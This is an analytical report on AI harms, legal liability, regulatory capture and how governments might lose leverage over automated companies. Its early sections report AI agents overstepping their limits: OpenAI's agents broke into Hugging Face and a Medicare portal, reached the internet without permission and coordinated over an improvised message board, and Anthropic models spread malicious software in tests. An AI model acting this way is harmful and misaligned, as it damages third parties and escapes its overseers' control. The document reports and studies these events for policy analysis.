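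Still, a government is worse off without a culprit. Companies take more care when they expect to pay for the harm they do, and a lawsuit can force them to hand over documents that legislators would otherwise never see. A named wrongdoer also gives the public somebody to be angry with. A general rule instead imposes losses on companies and shareholders who can each truthfully say that their own part made no difference.

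### The attack on Hugging Face

In the AI incidents of 2026, software did things that nobody had ordered, so the law may not always be able to find a responsible person.

When Hugging Face disclosed the July attack by OpenAI's agents, it had reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on July 21, within ten days of the break-in.

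At OpenAI, knowledge of the danger did not reach the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, and the hacking tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

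This was a problem of many hands within one company. It delayed people in noticing the danger but did not prevent them from stopping the agents once they had noticed. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on July 19, a day before it connected them to Hugging Face. Because it controlled all the agents, it could stop them without knowing whom they had harmed.

A coalition of state attorneys general then demanded more transparency from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported separate queries from Congress in September. Republican Senator Josh Hawley gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behavior, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging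 Face incident*. Reuters reported on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI. But according to Axios, that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it was not a response to the attack.

OpenAI described the attack as a warning shot in which agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejected that view when he sued the company on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth before safety. If he is right, there was no responsibility gap, because a gap exists only if nobody could have foreseen what the machines would do. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

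California's lawsuit names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and leaves room for 100 more, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. California also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. Those demands could cost the company far more, but no court has ruled yet.

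Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of the 80 or so incidents public. Bonta's office learned of the rest because it had a company to investigate. If the harm came from an economic trend, there would be no one to subpoena.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in wrongly configured tests that involved a contractor. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. In such a case, the developer can blame whoever set up the test, and the contractor can blame the developer whose model did the damage. A court might take years to settle that dispute, but Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills without having to settle it first.

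### The Medicare portal

Australia's public health insurance system, Medicare, took much longer to find out that an AI agent had hacked one of its websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On June 19 an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. On September 10 it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public.

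Staff at the agency opened the email the next day and confirmed the weakness four days after that. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email and 92 days after the intrusion, so 83 of those days passed before OpenAI notified the government. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive in early September, about a week before the notification.

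OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said employees had treated the breach as a technical problem and wanted to discuss it with their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*. Nobody seems to have decided to withhold the breach from ministers. The message went through people whose jobs did not include informing ministers, and responsibility usually gets lost this way in large organizations. Kwon said OpenAI had since changed its procedures and had notified the state of New South Wales of a later intrusion within 48 hours.

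The company is unlikely to be penalized for the Medicare breach. The agent broke no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government nevertheless accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a new regulator that can impose penalties, compulsory reporting of incidents, and perhaps a criminal offense of failing to prevent AI from breaking the law. Such an offense could avoid arguments about what the machine or its maker intended. Companies can now choose whether to disclose intrusions by their agents, but OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report them, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

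Australia's response is good evidence that a government can act without a conviction, a lawsuit or even much damage, since the prime minister called the hack minor. But the new rules are not yet law, and the government plans to introduce them in 2027. The public also had a foreign company to be angry with.

The main limit of all these cases is that in each, one identifiable developer had trained the agents, so they test the responsibility gap much better than the problem of many hands. In Critch and Russell's taxonomy they would not count as diffusion of responsibility. The attack on Hugging Face is closest to their category "bigger than expected", which includes leaks from laboratories, or to "willful indifference" if Bonta's account is correct. In the basin example, by contrast, no company's staff could save the water by shutting down their own pumps.

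### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Strict liability makes whoever runs an activity pay for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. Nissenbaum recommended it for some kinds of software in 1996. It deals with the responsibility gap because victims no longer have to show that anyone could have foreseen what the machine did, but they must still show which company caused the harm. Courts could make each of the 1,000 companies pay a thousandth of the cost of the dry basin. This would work where meters record how much each company pumps, but not for a gradual loss of human control, because courts would have no sum of money to divide.

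Strict liability is also a weak deterrent against very large disasters. If a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected cost to everyone else is $10 billion. Because the company can never pay more than it is worth, its own expected payment is only $100 million, or 1% of that cost. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that point to a risk of catastrophe, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. The attack on Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate, although a court would have to estimate how much worse it could have been.

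If the law required every automated company to carry insurance, victims could collect more than the company owned. The insurer would also have a financial reason to inspect its clients and charge the careless ones more. This could work well for break-ins and industrial accidents. However, insurers set prices from records of past losses and rely on most clients making no claim in any given year. There has never been a production web, and if one ended badly, every client would be part of the same disaster. Insurers would probably refuse to cover it or limit what they paid, and insurance would then give the companies no reason to reduce the risk.

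### A company for each group of AI agents

A victim can sue only after finding out whose AI caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that lets its AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, federal agents come to the door because the household has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that authorized the connection.

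One proposed remedy is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits under its own name, and a public registry would record its owners. An AI manager would hold a digital key and give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check the permission before each deal, so investigators could later trace any action to an A-corp and its owners.

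Arbel and colleagues think that holding owners liable is necessary but will not be enough, since owners cannot watch every decision. They compare AI agents with employees, who can choose not to commit crimes that their employers may be unable to prevent. An A-corp that had to pay damages would have less money for computing power, which its AI needs to pursue any goal. The AI would therefore have a reason to avoid harm that leads to damages, whether or not it is conscious or can feel fear.

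The proposal keeps limited liability for the owners, partly to encourage them to register. Owners could exploit this by running dangerous agents through A-corps with almost no assets. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay when they have put too little money into a company, and that legislators could remove the protection if it proved too generous. They also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. The law would have to require AI agents to show their credentials and businesses to check them, with joint liability for those that did not.

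A-corps would do little to assign responsibility for a production web. The companies in these stories already have names, owners and boards, and lawsuits against them fail for other reasons. An A-corp's AI would learn to avoid harms for which courts can make it pay, but most gradual harms aren't of that kind. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge the objection that A-corps might speed up gradual disempowerment, but reply that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or license companies according to their record. These measures would require voters to still control their governments once the companies are rich.

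The registry might be more useful for a halt than the liability. It would let statisticians count the trade between automated companies, which official figures do not separate. And if banks and suppliers had to check credentials before every deal, a government could cut a company off from them by suspending its credentials, without sending anyone to its plants. That would work while the companies still dealt with people and with human-overseen companies that obey the law. Once they traded almost entirely with one another, as they do at the end of the stories, two automated companies that both wanted a deal could skip the check.

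## Lobbying and regulatory capture by automated companies

A government would cut automated companies off from their banks and suppliers only if it wanted to, and the companies would have good reason to dissuade it. Lobbying plays almost no part in the slow-failure stories of 2021, but Kulveit and colleagues make it a large part of their explanation. Whether they are right to do so depends on how often industries win over the governments that regulate them, and on what changes when software does the lobbying.

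### What capture means

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation. A state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidize, and an industry can use those powers to keep out competitors. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people came to use it for his idea.

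His reasoning depends on how many people share the costs and benefits. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and would be worth $20 to each of 100 million people. The rule would be a good one, with $2 billion of benefits for $1 billion of costs. But each company would willingly pay lawyers a few million dollars to block it, and hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend $20. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups organize more easily than large ones.

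Later scholars think Stigler went too far. Another essay in ProMarket calls his most famous line an overclaim, and Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, conclude that capture comes in degrees and in more than one form. In the weak form, companies influence the rules in their favor, but the public is still better off with the regulator than without it. A weakly captured regulator might still order a halt in an emergency. Carpenter also distinguishes Stigler's kind of capture, in which companies want rules that shut out rivals, from a "corrosive" kind, in which they get regulators to loosen rules or stop enforcing them. The corrosive kind is the greater threat to a halt, because automated companies only need the state to leave them alone.

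### Four ways a regulator can fail

Companies can influence officials without bribing them. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models of revolving doors (officials who hope for a job in the industry), lobbying with selective information, and coercive pressure. The production web stories use some of these mechanisms, as well as a failure that involves no influence on officials.

| How the regulator fails | What happens | Where the stories use it |
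|---|---|---|
| Outpaced | Honest officials cannot follow what the companies do | Version 1a of 2021; Story 1b of 2023 |
| Dependent on the companies for information | Officials know mainly what the companies report | Version 1c |
| Won over | Officials or voters come to want what the companies want | The "flash economy", with its gifts and flattering news; *Gradual Disempowerment* |
| Threatened | Officials expect to suffer if they act | The armed drones of the flash economy; the companies in Grey and Segerie's retelling that announce plans to leave |

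The end of version 1c is hard to place. Its officials are afraid of a civil war, but nobody has threatened them with one.

Governments in version 1a are outpaced rather than captured, so showing that AI companies usually lose political fights does not refute it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* treats the ways governments could fall behind as interchangeable, and requires only that they eventually do. That makes the story harder to refute, but it also means Critch has to explain why every route to competent regulation would fail.

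A law can make a government dependent on the industry it regulates. California's SB 813, in its 2025 version, proposed that private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits in return. If developers chose and paid their certifier, they could choose a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Even an honest agency that relied on these certifiers could end up approving whatever they approved. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and that people have a way to report auditors' misconduct.

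Officials can also sincerely adopt an industry's view. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, explains capture partly through culture, using a case study of the rules on digital trade in international agreements. The "third face of power" is a term from political theory for influence over what people want and believe. Such influence leaves no payment to trace, and the officials would truthfully deny that anyone had paid for their support.

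### The loop between money and policy

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which companies use economic power to win policies that bring them more of it. No company needs to plan this loop, because each has a reason to protect its own profits. Companies can also influence voters through the same links between economy, culture and state that voters use to restrain companies.

The researchers do not estimate how strong the loop between corporate income and political spending is, and it could either fade out or run away. Suppose companies spend 1% of any extra income on politics, and each dollar they spend brings them policies worth $20. An extra $100 of income then leads to $1 of political spending, which brings in another $20. That $20 leads to 20 cents of political spending, which brings in $4, and so on until the total extra income settles at $125. The loop runs away only if each dollar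 of political spending brings in at least $100, or if companies raise the share they spend to at least 5%.

Nobody knows the real return on political spending, but there is reason to doubt that it is enormous. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much the government has to hand out. If a dollar reliably bought $100 of favorable policy, companies would spend far more than they do. This reasoning is weaker for automated companies, because if AI made each political dollar five times as effective, a return of $20 would become $100.

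### What automated lobbying would change

Software can read every draft rule in every state, write a detailed response to each, and track which officials are undecided. A company that could not afford a lobbyist in all fifty state capitals could afford this. But citizens can use AI too. A person who would not spend an afternoon lobbying over $20 might let an AI assistant spend a minute on it, which would reduce the advantage that Stigler attributed to small groups. Officials would then not have time to read every submission. They would probably rely on AI to do it, and whoever supplied that AI would have some influence over what officials noticed.

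The best evidence on whether AI would also be more convincing comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

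| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | About 16 hours of paid preparation | 9.7 points |
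| AI models | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 points |

The human experts had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

Speed explains most of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did as well as the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. This is a problem for an agency that depends on companies for information, because an official who took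 ten minutes to check each of 37 claims would need more than six hours to check a 14-minute conversation.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

However, most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, a median of ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI no longer had a detectable advantage on a new donation after four and a half months. A company that wanted lasting support would have to keep talking to people, which AI can do at little expense, but the study did not test whether the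 effects of repeated conversations add up. The participants were also paid strangers who had agreed to a long chat. The AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), so it might be smaller still among specialist officials.

Hackenburg and colleagues think such persuasion could concentrate power in two ways. Rich organizations might get the best systems first. Alternatively, if everyone had them, developers could sway every dispute by deciding which positions their models will argue. They also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigns against richer opponents.

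Automation would remove one more restraint, the people inside a company who object. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to a group that opposes strict AI regulation and planned to give another $25 million. He withdrew the second gift after OpenAI's employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report from November 2026. A company with no staff would face no such protest, and it would have no insiders who could take its documents, as people did in the tobacco industry. But its software might keep far more complete records than human lobbyists do, and a court could demand them.

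### What the AI industry's money bought in 2026

Leading the Future, the group Brockman backed, is a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 and described its goal as a "consistent national regulatory framework for AI" (Leading the Future, 2025), which in practice means federal rules in place of state ones. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes separate arms for Democratic and Republican candidates, and a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests heavily in AI, were among the largest donors.

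A rival network, Public First, supports stricter oversight. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that the network's Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation, according to Gold's (2025) CNN report, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

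| Network | Spending in the campaign | Candidates backed | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races undecided |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats, NDTV Profit reported. Contested races are better evidence, and the industry has done poorly in them. Two industry committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier. The industry's individual donors did no better where they gave most. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans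 in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

Money seems to have counted for more in the primaries, where few people vote and candidates are less well known. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that a six-figure ad buy helped Laurie Buckhout win a crowded Republican primary in North Carolina. She lost in November. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to a count HR NEWS took from The Intercept, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

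The best-known primary was in New York, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He lost in June even though Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, so his defeat was not a clear victory for industry money. Being the industry's target even helped him at first, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025).

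Funding a candidate does not guarantee the candidate's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors oppose. The spending might still influence policy by making other politicians afraid to propose such rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If she is right, some bills would never be introduced, and election results cannot show that effect.

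### Quiet issues and noisy ones

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offered a general explanation for this mixed record in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied hostile takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted because voters paid no attention. Lobbyists' expertise and contacts count for much less when an issue becomes prominent and politicians can win votes by opposing the lobbyists.

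AI became a prominent political issue. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said it would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. The industry had already lost one very public fight in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Leading the Future's advertisements seem designed to keep AI regulation out of public attention. Gold noted that one of the first, for a candidate in Texas, did not mention AI regulation and praised only "promoting American technology investment".

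If a production web formed in public view, with voters as wary as they were in 2026, companies would find it hard to buy their way out of a halt. But people would lose control mostly through decisions that few voters follow, such as which purchases need a person's approval, how much an overseer must understand, and when a company has to report an incident. By the time the public paid attention, those decisions might have left officials without the records or legal powers they needed.

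Companies that want no rules also have an easier task than their opponents, because a federal law has to pass both houses and escape a veto. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Forty-one senators could therefore protect automated companies without winning the public debate.

Rivalry among the companies gives some protection. Anthropic paid for a campaign against one that OpenAI's president helped to fund, and each side had reason to publicize what the other was doing. But both sides promote AI, and neither campaigned to stop it. Automated steel and robot companies might similarly fight over tariffs but agree that they should not have to wait for human approval. Only companies that already use human review have a commercial interest in making it compulsory, since the rule would burden only their rivals. If competition shrinks those companies,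 the richest lobby for keeping people in charge shrinks with them.

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that big technology companies will shape any new law about their technology, so governments should mostly rely on old, general rules about harm, fraud and contracts. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, which only insiders can understand. It helps less with a production web, because general law takes effect only once a victim can show who caused the harm. A short rule, such as one that requires a named person to approve any sale of farmland, would be harder for lobbyists to weaken unnoticed.

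### Telling capture from ordinary disagreement

People often call a decision "capture" because they dislike it. Carpenter proposed a stricter test, under which anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in terms others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

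New York's RAISE Act shows how hard it is to prove regulatory capture. The bill that the legislature approved in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign that December cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Technology companies had lobbied for a weaker law and got one. But Hochul also wanted New York's rules to match California's, which could have led to the same change without any lobbying. Someone could also reasonably argue that matching rules serve the public better than high fines.

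The federal government's main step in 2026 is just as ambiguous as evidence of capture. On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, and the Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". An industry that had captured its government would want an agreement like this, and technology billionaires had spent heavily to win Trump's favor. However, he had also argued for light regulation because of competition with China, and there was no earlier federal rule for the accord to weaken.

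Researchers could learn more by watching what officials do when a company reverses its position on a bill. If friendly legislators reverse theirs within weeks, with no new evidence about the bill, persuasion on the merits is an unlikely explanation. Researchers could also compare the wording of laws with drafts that lobbyists submitted, or a legislator's votes before and after receiving money. Comparing legislators who received money with those who did not is less useful, because donors pick people who already agree with them.

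Carpenter's requirement of intent would be the hardest to meet for an automated company. Its software might lobby only because lobbying had raised profits before, without any director having decided that it should. Investigators would then have to infer the purpose from behavior, for instance by checking whether the company stopped lobbying on a rule once the rule no longer cost it anything. That would require the company's records, which regulators in the stories either cannot read or receive from the company itself.

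## Whether governments would still need their citizens

A government might stop acting for its citizens even if it was free of corruption, quick to act, and not won over by lobbyists. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they need them to pay taxes, work, staff the police and the army, and obey most laws willingly. If AI supplied all this, elections could go on as before while politicians lost little by ignoring voters.

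### Taxes, work, soldiers and consent

Taxes are the easiest of these to measure. Suppose a country taxes wages at 40% and income from capital, such as profits and rents, at 20%, and wages make up 60% of national income. The government collects 32% of national income, three quarters of it from wages. If automation cuts wages to 10% of national income, the government collects 22%. To get back to 32%, it would have to tax capital at about 31%, and capital would then supply seven eighths of its revenue.

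Governments would probably run short of money long before they could do without taxpayers. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labor more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and schooling. In its main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but tax receipts grow more slowly. If public services keep up with demand, the budget deficit rises by nearly 1% of output, but if the government freezes services, the deficit falls by 1.5%. The model leaves out unemployment, which would make the shortfall worse. So even moderate automation gives a government a reason to spend less on its citizens while it still depends on their taxes.

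Governments also need skilled workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need, and the need for willing soldiers, encouraged states to build public schools and extend political rights. Software that did the skilled work would remove one reason to pay for the schools. It could also replace the officials and judges who now use discretion when applying the law. Citizens might get faster decisions and less petty corruption, but they would find it harder to understand or challenge a decision.

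A government that relies on soldiers and police cannot badly mistreat their families, and they can refuse an order to shoot. Automated weapons would remove both restraints, and automated surveillance could stop a protest before it began. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), however, argues that AI would make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Software has no loyalty or sense of honor, threats of punishment do not guide it as they guide people, and outsiders can hack it. A ruler would also face more unemployed citizens with a grievance. OpenAI's loss of control over its own agents in July 2026 supports the point about loyalty, but a ruler whose automated police disobeyed would not necessarily treat citizens better, and the police could also endanger them.

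Consent means that most people pay taxes and follow rules without being forced. People can withdraw it by striking or refusing to pay, but this hurts a government only as long as it needs their work and money. Votes don't depend on the voter's economic usefulness, since a pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's. But Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them, and what existing law means. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing much of what the government does.

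### What oil did to governments

No government has yet drawn most of its revenue from AI, so the closest evidence comes from "rentier states", which are funded mainly by payments for a natural resource, usually oil. Oil supplies about 75% of the Saudi government's revenue. Rulers of such states can tax people lightly and spend generously on supporters, and people who pay little tax may demand less say in government. The "resource curse" is the broader idea that natural resource wealth harms the country that has it.

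Ross's 2013 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, finds good evidence that oil helps autocracies last. A meta-analysis of 29 studies concluded that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2006, no autocracy with a high oil income successfully became a democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800 and methods that allow for lasting differences between countries, they found no systematic sign of a resource curse. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries with significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute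 the change to governments in the developing world taking over, in the 1970s, the oil profits that foreign companies had kept.

The size of the effect is still in dispute. Oil also makes countries richer, which may help democracy and offset some of the harm. Researchers also disagree about why oil protects autocrats. The argument about AI depends on the explanation that governments stop listening to citizens once they no longer need their taxes, and Ross describes the cross-country statistical support for it as somewhat fragile. He also reports a field experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora, in which people monitored officials more if they thought of public money as their taxes, but not if they thought of it as a windfall. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, but it comes from one district and concerns how citizens behave, not whether officials respond.

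Some rulers with oil wealth still provide for their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar oil and gas income per person from 1995 to 2014 and had each been under one ruler since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to the ruler's fear of revolt. Automated police could greatly reduce that fear, so Oman's example offers little reassurance about AI.

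### Whether democracy comes first

When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a competent, largely honest civil service. It put the money into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had relatively strong democracies did not. Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls had no effect on democracies or deeply entrenched autocracies, but made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic.

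*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that compares AI with oil, contrasts Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo. This is weak evidence that good institutions explain their different outcomes because, as one reader objected, the two countries differ in too many other ways. The studies of many countries are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the political system a country has when the AI money arrives matters more than the money. On this evidence, established democracies would probably survive, while one-party states would become harder to change. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, an established democracy, and China, a one-party state.

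However, oil replaced only citizens' taxes. Norway still needed Norwegians to teach, police the streets and serve in the army, and even the Gulf monarchies need people to guard their rulers. Rulers also know that oil runs out, so they have some reason to prepare their people for other work. AI could replace taxpayers, officials and soldiers within the same few decades, and it would not run out. The survival of democracies that found oil is therefore only limited evidence that democracies would survive AI.

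The order in which governments automate tasks may matter too. A government that lived on AI profits but still had human soldiers and officials would resemble today's oil democracies, which have mostly stayed democratic. A ruler who automated the police and army first could ignore the public while still taxing its wages. Governments that want to stay answerable to the public should probably automate their security forces last, but competition with other countries pushes them to automate them early.

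### Why governments might care anyway

Officials and their families need water and oxygen whether or not the government needs anyone's taxes, so officials have a strong reason to stop companies from using up the supply. This is a good objection to the ending of the production web stories, in which everybody dies. It is a weaker objection to the claim that governments would neglect their citizens, because rulers can look after a small circle, including their own families, at everyone else's expense, as in Equatorial Guinea.

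Rulers also have a selfish reason to keep control of profitable companies. In the 1970s almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized the local assets of foreign oil companies. A government that did the same to automated companies would have carried out a halt, even if control passed to a small elite. But automated companies are harder to take over than oil fields, because the new owners could hire engineers to run the wells but might find nobody who could run an automated company without its software. A government that wanted the profits would also have no reason to close the companies down, and in the tax example it would lose most of its revenue by doing so.

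Another objection is that constitutions outlast the conditions that produced them. Nobody needs peasant armies or mass factory labor any more, but countries that gave the vote to soldiers and workers have not taken it back. Politicians still court pensioners, who no longer work. But the rules may survive and still restrain politicians less. Ross describes five studies of local government in the United States, Brazil and Argentina that all found that windfalls kept elected officials in office longer. In Brazil, a 10% rise in transfers from the federal government went with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found. These places still held elections, but the elections were worse at removing bad officials. In these cases, though, people still staffed the courts and the audit office, and human auditors caught the corruption.

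People might also keep their influence by owning the AI. If wages fell to 10% of national income but every household owned shares, governments could tax the dividends and would still need to keep shareholders happy. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that if AI can replace nearly all human labor, the main worry is that society would have less reason to care about people in general, while those already in power would become more effective and harder to remove. It considers this a bigger worry than inequality between rich and poor people. Shares also give people influence only if a court or government enforces their claims, so shareholders would depend on a state that no longer needed their work. Even so, a government would find it harder to ignore millions of voters who owned the companies than millions who lived on its payments.

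### Taxing the use of AI

Several proposals aim to secure citizens a share of AI's income before governments lose interest in them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes for a customer. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed for tokens. The revenue would go to the customer's country, which matters because AI companies can move their profits abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that a robot tax misses most of these profits. It covers machines in the country, but a foreign company can charge local businesses a license fee for its AI and book the income elsewhere. In the simulation, only a levy on AI revenue or on the fee itself taxes that income.

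Companies could understate their token counts, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud providers that run the models to check them. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, a method Norway has used for oil. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's inner workings. The researchers concede that the first two checks don't work yet. They also have no ready solution for companies that run models on their own computers, though they suggest an international register of advanced chips.

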